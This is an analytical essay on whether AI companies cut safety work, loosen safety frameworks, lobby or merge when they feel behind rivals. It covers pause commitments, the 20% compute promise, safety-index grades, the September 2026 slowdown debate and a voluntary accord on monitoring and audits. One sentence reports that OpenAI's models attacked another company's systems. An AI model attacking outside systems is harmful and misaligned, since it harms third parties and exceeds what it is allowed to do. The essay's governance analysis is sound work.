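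Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause and cited Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute. The Decoder noted that the update came shortly after reports that OpenAI had shortened its safety reviews. Experts who graded OpenAI for the institute in 2026 said the clause was one way the company had retreated from earlier commitments.

The conditions reasonably address some of this, because the clause would do little harm if OpenAI relaxed a safeguard only when doing so added no meaningful risk. But OpenAI itself judges whether it has met the conditions. An internal group of safety leaders makes recommendations, and the company's leadership decides.

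OpenAI wasn't clearly behind when it wrote the clause. Altman had said in January that the company would keep a lead, though a smaller one than before. In the update that included the clause, OpenAI also dropped persuasion from the risks the framework covers, without mentioning competitors. It said it would handle persuasion through rules on political use and investigations of misuse. Competition therefore can't easily explain everything OpenAI loosened that day.

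OpenAI isn't known to have used the clause. During its pause over cybersecurity in August 2026, it made its safeguards stricter. That was not a full test, because Anthropic had restricted access to its own most capable cybersecurity model, so OpenAI had no obvious excuse to use the clause. OpenAI has since published a separate document on its legal obligations, but it still calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

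### Anthropic gives up its promise to pause

Anthropic went further than OpenAI and gave a longer explanation. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, defined capability levels and the safeguards each required. As GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. On 24 February 2026, it replaced that commitment with plans for itself and more demanding recommendations for the whole industry. It said it could not promise to follow the recommendations alone.

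Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes a collective action problem. It says that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for. According to PC Gamer, Jared Kaplan told Time magazine that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

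Anthropic's earlier promise already had an exception. A footnote in the 2024 version let the company lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protections, provided Anthropic acknowledged the risk and pressed the US government to act. The 2026 revision made this exception the normal rule.

Anthropic now makes its strictest promises only in certain situations. One promise applies if Anthropic has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. A highly capable model is roughly one that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost or double the pace of AI progress. In that situation, Anthropic will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. The promise lasts until Anthropic no longer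 *believes* it has a significant lead.

Of the rules in these frameworks, this one most directly ties safety effort to perceived lag. A rumour about a competitor could end the promise whether or not it was true. The promise resembles Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which the leader takes as much care as its lead allows. Because leads at the frontier usually last weeks or months, Anthropic may rarely have the clear evidence that the promise requires.

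Anthropic makes another promise for when it has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model can show the model is safe. It will then match or exceed those competitors' overall level of protection, and delay if necessary. The promise doesn't cover the situation people worry about most, in which a close competitor is careless or Anthropic can't tell whether it is. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in. In April it added that it might also pause in other circumstances, but didn't promise to.

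Conditional promises aren't necessarily worse than unconditional ones. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms hold back because each knows that if it races, the other will too. This works only if each can see what the other is doing, which is why the missing information matters. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model supports the old, unconditional policy, while Gan's is closer to Anthropic's view that one company's restraint achieves little. No company is known to have paused because Anthropic had promised to, but Anthropic never had to carry out its promise, so the effect of a real pause is unknown.

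Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and that some concluded no AI company's safety commitments are worth much. One Future of Life Institute expert said the retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". But OpenAI had added its clause ten months earlier, so the retreat didn't begin with Anthropic.

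Anthropic says in its defence that it always intended to revise the policy and that the new version adds other checks. The new policy requires the company to publish a risk report every three to six months and set public goals for its safety work. If the company relies heavily on the argument that competitors are just as dangerous, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must approve the report. Anthropic also says it will keep certain protections whatever others do, including those against helping people who have basic technical training make known biological or chemical weapons.

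Anthropic was not clearly behind when it made the change. ChatGPT had far more users, but Menlo Ventures estimated that Anthropic had the largest share of the business market, and Anthropic announced Mythos Preview six weeks after the change. The staff member who led the revision had been pushing for it for about a year, so it was probably not a sudden reaction to a competitor's launch. Judging by his remark, Kaplan seems to have feared that Anthropic would fall behind if it paused. Semafor noted that the heads of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation.

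### The 20% promise

Safety frameworks rarely specify how much a company will spend on safety, but OpenAI once made a specific commitment. In July 2023 it set up a team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over the next four years.

OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year later. Its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, the same week that OpenAI launched GPT-4o, and OpenAI moved the remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune then reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power and had never come close to providing the promised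 20%.

The promise was also smaller than it sounded. It covered 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, not 20% of later totals. If the company's computing power had tripled every year, that amount would have been less than 1% of the total by July 2026. OpenAI also didn't say how it would spread the amount over the four years, so it could have given the team very little in the first year and still have kept the promise.

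OpenAI was the clear leader for most of this time, since GPT-4 stayed at the top of Epoch's index for about a year. Its chips were scarce partly because its products were so popular. In November 2023 it paused new paid ChatGPT subscriptions because it couldn't keep up with demand. A race may still have influenced the decision, since a leader can worry about losing its lead. But this is the best-documented case of an AI company failing to deliver resources it had promised for safety, and the company wasn't behind.

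### Staff and money

Published figures on safety staff are rare. The Future of Life Institute asked companies in 2026 how many full-time technical staff worked mainly on AI safety research. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams without giving numbers. Only the Chinese company Z.ai gave a number, "10+", for a team that works on the safety of its current products.

Other figures come from individual employees. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI over safety concerns, told Fortune in August 2024 that the number of people there working on the safety of very advanced AI had fallen from about 30 to about 16. He is a critic of the company, and OpenAI may have replaced some of the people he counted as lost with staff working on other kinds of safety. At Google DeepMind, by contrast, Rohin Shah and two colleagues wrote that month that their safety and alignment team had grown 39% in 2023 and another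 37% so far in 2024.

Google declared its code red just before that period and was behind OpenAI in chatbots throughout it. The team's growth is therefore evidence against the claim that companies cut all their safety work when they feel behind. But the team mostly did long-term research, whereas the code red affected the reviews that could delay a product. A company can hire more safety researchers and still give its reviewers less say over a launch. The growth rates also don't show whether the team grew faster than the rest of Google's AI staff.

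The largest sum linked to AI safety is only loosely connected to how carefully a company tests its models. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit connected to the company, had made an initial commitment of $25 billion to curing diseases and to "AI resilience", which includes independent testing and safety research. OpenAI didn't say how the foundation would divide the money. The foundation planned to invest at least $1 billion in the year from March 2026. Its grants to outsiders could rise while OpenAI gave its own testers less time.

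Far more money goes into faster development than into safety. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on expanding AI over five years. In September, OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to go public at valuations of trillions of dollars, and Mills writes that they need steadily better models to justify those prices. This pressure affects the leading company as much as those behind it, because investors who expected it to be first will be disappointed if it slows down.

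Share offerings are unlikely to reveal safety budgets. Companies that sell shares in the United States have to report their spending on research and development, but accounting rules don't require a separate figure for safety. These companies also have to describe the risks to their business. Lawyers draft these descriptions to cover every serious danger they can think of, so a warning about competition would not show that managers thought they were behind.

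### Do laggards get worse safety grades?

The AI Safety Index offers the broadest comparison of safety practices. For the July 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, including their answers to a survey, and grouped it under 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance. Seven experts then gave each company a letter grade in the areas they knew about. They graded against fixed standards rather than ranking the companies, and decided for themselves how to weight the indicators. The institute averaged each company's grades within each area and then averaged across the areas, counting an A as 4.0 and a C as 2.0.

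The second column of the table shows which companies had the strongest public models in mid-2026.

| Company | Among the strongest? | Winter 2025 grade | Summer 2026 grade | Score | Answered the survey? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | C+ | C | 2.28 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | C | C | 2.01 | Yes |
| Meta | No | D | D+ | 1.32 | Yes |
| Z.ai | No | D | D- | 0.88 | Yes |
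| Alibaba Cloud | No | D- | D- | 0.87 | No |
| xAI | No | D | F | 0.65 | No |
| DeepSeek | No | D | F | 0.47 | No |
| Mistral | No | Not graded | F | 0.33 | No |

The three companies with the strongest models also have the three highest grades. If capability and grades were unrelated, there would be a 1 in 84 chance of this. Being behind could explain the other companies' lower grades, but so could several other things.

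Openness is the most obvious one. The five companies that answered the survey took the top five places, although Z.ai beat Alibaba Cloud by only 0.01. Answering was one of the indicators, and the answers gave the experts more to credit. The institute acknowledges that it can't easily tell poor safety practices from undisclosed ones, and that it can't verify what companies tell it. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), the institute's announcement of the winter edition, also linked the gap between the top companies and the rest to limited disclosure and weak evidence of safety processes.

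The companies also work under different laws and have different views of AI's risks. None of the three Chinese companies has published a safety framework, and the institute says their grades largely reflect Chinese regulation. Mistral hasn't published one either, and its leaders play down the risks of advanced AI. A company with weaker models may also have less to test. The index gives credit for expensive trials of whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, but these would be a poor use of money for a company whose model is nowhere near able to do so.

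Some low grades reflect actual harm, though. xAI failed the section on current harms after reports that people had used its Grok chatbot to make sexual images of minors. The index also partly measures agreement with the institute's politics. One indicator is whether a company endorsed a 2025 statement the institute organised, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe.

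Changes over time are more informative than a single ranking, because a company's country and founding ideals mostly stay the same from one edition to the next. Two of the trailing companies moved in opposite directions. Meta rose from sixth to fourth after publishing a more detailed framework, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. But xAI had, for the first time, not answered the survey, and Meta updated its framework as American and European legal deadlines approached. The institute had also added two indicators and a new expert since the winter, so small changes in grade may mean little.

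The experts' most serious complaint was that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause if their models became too dangerous. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system was weakening before governments had replaced it. Three of the four had the best models in the world, so trailing on capability can't be the main reason.

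### Why nobody has compared spending before and after

To test directly whether companies spend less on safety when they think they are behind, a researcher would need regular spending figures from before and after managers came to think so. None of these companies publishes such figures. A detailed account of a company's computing power would help its competitors, and a low figure for safety would invite criticism.

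Even a company willing to publish its safety budget would have to decide what counts as safety spending, since some safety work also improves the product, and protecting a model from theft also protects a trade secret. A company could double its reported safety budget by reclassifying such work as safety, without changing the work its employees do.

It is also unclear which comparison to use, and a company and its critics could cite accurate figures that point in opposite directions. Suppose a company uses 20 of its 100 units of computing power for safety one year and 40 of 300 the next. The amount used for safety has doubled, but its share of the total has fallen from 20% to 13%. If the company released one model in the first year and four in the second, the amount used for safety per model has also halved on average.

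Safety cuts are also hard to detect because managers at the frontier may feel behind for only a few weeks. OpenAI planned for its December 2025 code red to last eight weeks. If a company cut its safety work by 30% for that long and then returned to normal, its total for the year would fall by less than 5%, which ordinary hiring could hide. To detect such a cut, researchers would need records of the staff hours and computing power used for safety tests on each model before its release. The outside evaluators that Anthropic plans to bring in could keep these records without revealing the company's total budget, but they would also need to know what its managers believed about their competitors at the time.

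## Lobbying and mergers among AI companies

AI companies keep their safety budgets private, but they do much of their lobbying in public and can't hide a merger for long. Lobbying and mergers are therefore better documented responses to competition than changes in safety testing. The record needs careful reading, though, because executives make most of the statements in it to persuade somebody.

### Why rank might affect lobbying

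In 1983 the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman described a strategy they called "raising rivals' costs." A company can profit from a rule that raises its own costs if the rule hurts its rivals more. One of their examples was a mandatory product standard, which can shut out competitors while costing a company that already meets it almost nothing.

Suppose a law makes every AI company spend $100 million a year on outside audits. A leader that sells a billion units of work a year pays 10 cents a unit, while a competitor that sells 50 million units pays $2. If the competitor has to raise its prices or leave the market, the leader may be able to charge 30 cents more a unit. That would earn the leader an extra $200 million a year after paying for audits. On this theory, leaders should favour expensive rules and laggards should oppose them.

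A second theory is that a company that is behind may ask for a pause to gain time to catch up, or oppose a rule that would keep the companies in their current order, depending on the kind of slowdown. Suppose company A is six months ahead of company B. If governments ban models above a certain level of capability, B benefits because A reaches the limit first and has to wait while B catches up. If they halve everybody's speed instead, A benefits because B needs a year to reach the point where A is now.

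Together, the two theories can explain almost any position a company takes. If a laggard supports a slowdown, the explanation is that it wants to catch up, and if it opposes one, that it fears getting stuck in second place. A leader that asks for strict rules may want to burden its competitors, but it would also ask for them if it sincerely feared its own technology.

### The September 2026 debate

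Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown appeared on 12 September 2026, the same day as Nolan's (2026) report, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*. Anthropic had long hoped for a "race to the top", in which companies would compete on safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that this was no longer enough and that companies had to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up.

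ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes the three parts of Amodei's plan. First, companies would give outside evaluators offices, badges and laptops, and Anthropic immediately committed to this. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree, with their governments' help, on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. Third, those governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Of these agreements, Amodei thought a ban on using AI to make biological weapons was the most feasible, shared testing before release was harder, and a "speed limit" on self-improving AI was harder still.

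A speed limit preserves the leader's advantage, and Anthropic was arguably ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Amodei's company was winning the race at the time, with two profitable quarters in a row. Amodei wrote that whenever Anthropic asked for rules, people had accused it of "regulatory capture", meaning the use of regulation for its own benefit. But the one step Anthropic took immediately was to let outsiders watch its own work, which did not hold back its competitors.

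Sam Altman agreed that AI progress should be slower than it could be. He said OpenAI would also admit evaluators, and that it didn't need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before working on safety. OpenAI was behind Anthropic in revenue, but it was not simply following Amodei. A week before Amodei's essay, *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quoted OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as hoping that voluntary slowdowns would "become commonplace".

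Altman also said that monitoring and safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe) have "significant costs". OpenAI was already bearing some of these costs because it had introduced monitoring that summer. A rule that imposed them on competitors too would have helped OpenAI, as Salop and Scheffman's theory predicts. It would also have helped any company that wanted to be careful without falling behind.

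*Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) is the main source for the other executives' arguments. Demis Hassabis, whose company had some of the strongest models, said Amodei's direction was correct but the details needed work. Earlier in the year, he had proposed a standards body, probably funded by the industry, to develop tests for frontier models. His example was the organisation through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves.

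Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right", although his company, xAI, was behind its competitors. That summer he had suggested that competitors review each other's new models for a week or two, because they have an incentive to keep each other honest. Competitors do have that incentive, but the arrangement would also give a trailing company an early look at the leaders' models.

Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Meta was also behind, opposed a coordinated slowdown. He argued that AI companies already face "significant liability" for harm and that each can slow down on its own, as he said Meta had done with its Muse agent. According to ABC News, he also urged companies to use most of their computing power to serve people instead of racing to build AI that improves itself. That advice suited Meta because it has billions of users to serve.

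Gan's illustrative numbers show how little one company might achieve by slowing down alone. If one of the three racing companies cuts its research from 50% of its computing power to 10%, the other two cut theirs only to 46%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 68%. If all three have to cut to 10%, the chance falls to 52%. Zuckerberg's advice about computing power could therefore slow the race considerably if every company had to follow it, but he offered it as a choice for each company.

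Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that market forces were enough and that "we don't need new regulations". Neither theory fits Nvidia well, because it sells chips to competing AI companies and can do well whichever wins. It has more to lose from a slowdown that makes all of them buy fewer chips.

Microsoft's Satya Nadella took a position in between. He welcomed "deliberate pacing" and liked the idea of evaluators inside companies, but said that a handful of organisations must not control the process. Rules that favoured the leaders could hurt Microsoft because its own models trailed, or help it through its large stake in OpenAI.

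### The White House Accord

The companies did reach an agreement that month, but not the one Amodei had proposed. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of AI companies met for lunch and agreed to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Gan, it asks each company for four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended
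- a team that checks that these controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the results

The accord is voluntary, sets no penalties and doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI. Trump called it "morally binding", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

| Executive and company | Position in September 2026 | Coordinated slowdown | Accord |
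|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, Anthropic | At or near the front; ahead of OpenAI in revenue | Proposed it | Signed |
| Altman, OpenAI | At or near the front; behind Anthropic in revenue | Backed it | Signed |
| Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Among the top three | Backed it | Google signed |
| Musk, xAI | Behind | Backed it | Signed |
| Zuckerberg, Meta | Behind | Opposed it | Drafted it and signed |
| Nadella, Microsoft | Behind with its own models; investor in OpenAI | Gave qualified support | Did not sign |
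| Huang, Nvidia | Sells chips to competing AI companies | Opposed it | Signed |

The positions in the table come from outside measures because the executives' arguments are little guide to where they thought their companies stood. Excluding Microsoft and Nvidia, all three leaders and one of the two laggards backed the slowdown. This is weak evidence for either theory, because the only opponent would be a laggard 40% of the time even if rank made no difference. Musk and Zuckerberg also took opposite sides, though their companies were in similar positions.

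Recent accidents and warnings may explain the support for a slowdown better than the companies' rank does. OpenAI's models had attacked another company's systems that summer, and an Anthropic researcher had just resigned, warning of the danger to humanity. Supporting a slowdown also did not prove that a company was careful. Basu notes that on the day of the lunch, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the attacks.

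Zuckerberg, the main opponent of a coordinated slowdown among the AI developers, was the accord's chief architect. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traces the idea to a conversation at a state dinner the week before. *‘This is a start’* (Stan, 2026) adds that Zuckerberg circulated a draft before the lunch and that Huang helped gather support. The result was much closer to what Zuckerberg and Huang wanted than to Amodei's plan, so a lagging company seems to have lobbied successfully for rules that don't limit the pace of AI development.

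But Trump probably wouldn't have accepted a limit from anyone. *Read the deal* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that he promised that same day never to "stifle the growth" of AI. Amodei signed the accord but called it only "a start", a phrase Zuckerberg also used. In November, Amodei proposed principles for AI legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

Nadella and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the lunch, but neither Microsoft nor Amazon signed. Nadella's objection to control by a few companies may be why Microsoft didn't sign, but this is a guess. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, which Gan notes may raise antitrust concerns. Six large companies could carry out Salop and Scheffman's strategy by writing standards that smaller ones can't afford to meet.

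### Did companies change sides when their position changed?

Musk had supported a slowdown before, when his support looked more self-interested. In March 2023 he signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute asking companies to pause the training of models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. He had incorporated xAI about two weeks earlier, and announced it in July. xAI was nowhere near building a model as powerful as GPT-4, so a pause would have done Musk little harm and held back OpenAI.

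However, Musk had warned about AI for nearly a decade by then and later said he had never expected the pause to happen. In 2024 he also backed California's SB 1047, which would have required safety precautions for the most expensive models, including xAI's. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and the governor vetoed it. If the leading companies wanted regulation to raise their rivals' costs, they should have supported the bill, so their opposition counts against that theory.

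In May 2023, when OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead, Altman asked the US Senate for a new agency to license the most capable models. Two years later, after he had said OpenAI's lead was shrinking, he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". This change within one company fits the idea that companies favor regulation more when their lead is secure than when it is threatened. But the government had also become far more hostile to regulation, so OpenAI might have changed its message even if it had kept its lead. By September 2026, OpenAI was supporting mandatory national safety requirements, although it trailed Anthropic in revenue.

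Anthropic's lobbying fits Salop and Scheffman's theory less well than the company's critics suggest. In 2025 it endorsed another California bill, SB 53, whose strictest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A company trying to burden small competitors would have preferred a law without that exemption. The law could still burden a large competitor that was less prepared to comply.

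The French company Mistral behaved as the theory predicts a lagging company will. In late 2023, when it was less than a year old, it lobbied against binding rules for general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, argued that the law should regulate uses of AI rather than the technology itself. France, Germany and Italy also resisted strict rules, partly to keep European companies from falling further behind American ones. The final law kept the rules but reserved the strictest for the most powerful models. Two months after negotiators agreed on the law, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, and some European politicians felt misled about how independent the French company meant to be.

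Three trailing companies responded differently to the voluntary code of practice that the EU published in July 2025 to help companies comply with the act. Mistral was still behind, but this time it signed. Meta refused. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond what the law required. Meta had reason to feel behind after the recent poor reception of Llama 4, but Kaplan didn't cite this. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security and objected to other parts, especially the copyright chapter. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the whole code.

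Leading the Future, a political group, began in August 2025 with more than $100 million to support candidates who oppose strict state laws on AI. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife were among its main donors, in a personal capacity. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates who favour AI safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic were close competitors, so a difference in rank can hardly explain why Brockman and Anthropic funded opposite sides.

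Meta planned to spend $65 million on state elections, according to the New York Times. It also spent about $26 million on federal lobbying in 2025, compared with roughly $3 million each for OpenAI and Anthropic. These totals are weak evidence on whether companies that are behind lobby more, because Meta was far larger than the other two and also lobbies on privacy, children's safety and competition law.

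### Mergers and partnerships

Some race models imply that mergers could make AI safer, because companies in these models take more risks when they have more competitors. In Gan's model, two companies each use 11% of their computing power for research, three each use 50%, and four or more use as much as the model allows. But a merger between two laggards may create a stronger challenger. Most deals among AI companies also have not removed a leading competitor.

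Google merged two of its laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, in April 2023, four months after its code red. Sundar Pichai said the merger would speed up Google's progress and help it build more capable systems "more safely and responsibly". He didn't say that Google was behind, though its leaders plainly feared it was behind in chatbots. The merged company's long-term safety team grew over the next year and a half. In April 2024 Google also moved its Responsible AI teams from its research division into Google DeepMind, to bring them closer to the people building the models. That might give safety staff more influence, or it might make them more dependent on managers with a launch date to meet.

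SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, in a deal that valued xAI at about $250 billion. Musk said AI would soon need more electricity than the Earth could easily supply, and that the combined company would build solar-powered data centres in orbit. He didn't mention xAI being behind its competitors. xAI was also spending money very quickly, and SpaceX could help fund it, so a shortage of cash explains the deal at least as well as the reason Musk gave.

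Later that month The Verge quoted a former xAI employee who called safety "a dead org" there. Another source said the company was stuck trying to catch up with its competitors. Perceived lag and weak safety effort appear together in these accounts, but people who have left a company may judge it harshly. The merger can't have caused the weak safety effort, since the complaints were about the period before it.

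Apple came closest to admitting that it was behind. When it agreed in January 2026 to base its new Siri on Google's models, it said it had evaluated the options and found Google's technology the most capable. Apple had also just hired a new head of AI, Amar Subramanya, and put him in charge of its own models and of safety and evaluation. It hasn't published the size of the safety and evaluation team. Using Google's models could give Apple more time to check the finished product, or lead it to assume that Google had done the checking.

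Large companies have also hired smaller companies' teams without formally buying the companies. In March 2024, Microsoft hired Mustafa Suleyman and most of the staff of his company, Inflection, and reportedly paid about $650 million, mainly to license its technology. British regulators treated the deal as a merger but allowed it because they didn't expect it to harm competition much. Amazon hired the founders of Adept that June. Adept said that continuing to build its own general models would have required a lot of effort to raise money.

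Google made a similar deal in August 2024 with Character.AI, whose founders had left Google after it refused to release their chatbot, Meena. The deal, reportedly worth $2.7 billion, brought them back to Google. Character.AI said it would rely more on other companies' models.

Adept and Character.AI fit the prediction that a company far enough behind gives up, though both described the problem as the cost of building models rather than losing a race. It isn't publicly known what happened to the safety staff at Inflection and Adept. Character.AI kept running its chatbot, and that October, as a mother sued it over her son's suicide, it said it had hired a head of trust and safety and added safety engineers over the previous six months. Character.AI therefore increased its safety staff despite giving up, but it still had customers to protect and a lawsuit to answer.

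### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

In its April 2018 charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development could become a race without time for safety. It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". No race model predicts that a company that is behind will do this. OpenAI planned to settle the details case by case, but suggested that the promise might apply when the other project had "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

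OpenAI's promise to stop competing and help a competitor applies only if OpenAI is behind, whereas Anthropic's promise to delay dangerous models applies when Anthropic is clearly ahead. Both depend on what the company's own leaders believe. OpenAI's leaders would have to decide that a competitor was close to AGI, would reach it first, and was careful enough to deserve help. An executive who doubted any one of these could keep competing without breaking the promise, and when leads last only weeks, it is easy to doubt that a competitor will reach AGI first.

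OpenAI has never announced that it was acting on the promise in its charter. It responded to Google's Gemini 3 by declaring a code red, which didn't break the charter because a lead on benchmarks doesn't show that Google was close to AGI. Anthropic was a stronger candidate for OpenAI's help in September 2026, because OpenAI had just endorsed its plan for safer development and trailed it in revenue. But the two companies' best models were roughly level, and OpenAI's investors had funded it to compete. Altman offered to slow down alongside Anthropic, which is a much smaller concession than working for it.

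OpenAI came closest to joining a competitor in November 2023, in the days after its board dismissed Altman. According to press reports at the time, directors approached Amodei about leading OpenAI and possibly merging it with Anthropic, and he declined. OpenAI was ahead then, and the directors were looking for a new chief executive, so this was not the situation the charter describes.

Competitors have helped each other in smaller ways. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models for dangerous behaviour and published what they found. Both kept competing, and OpenAI launched GPT-5 about three weeks before the results came out.
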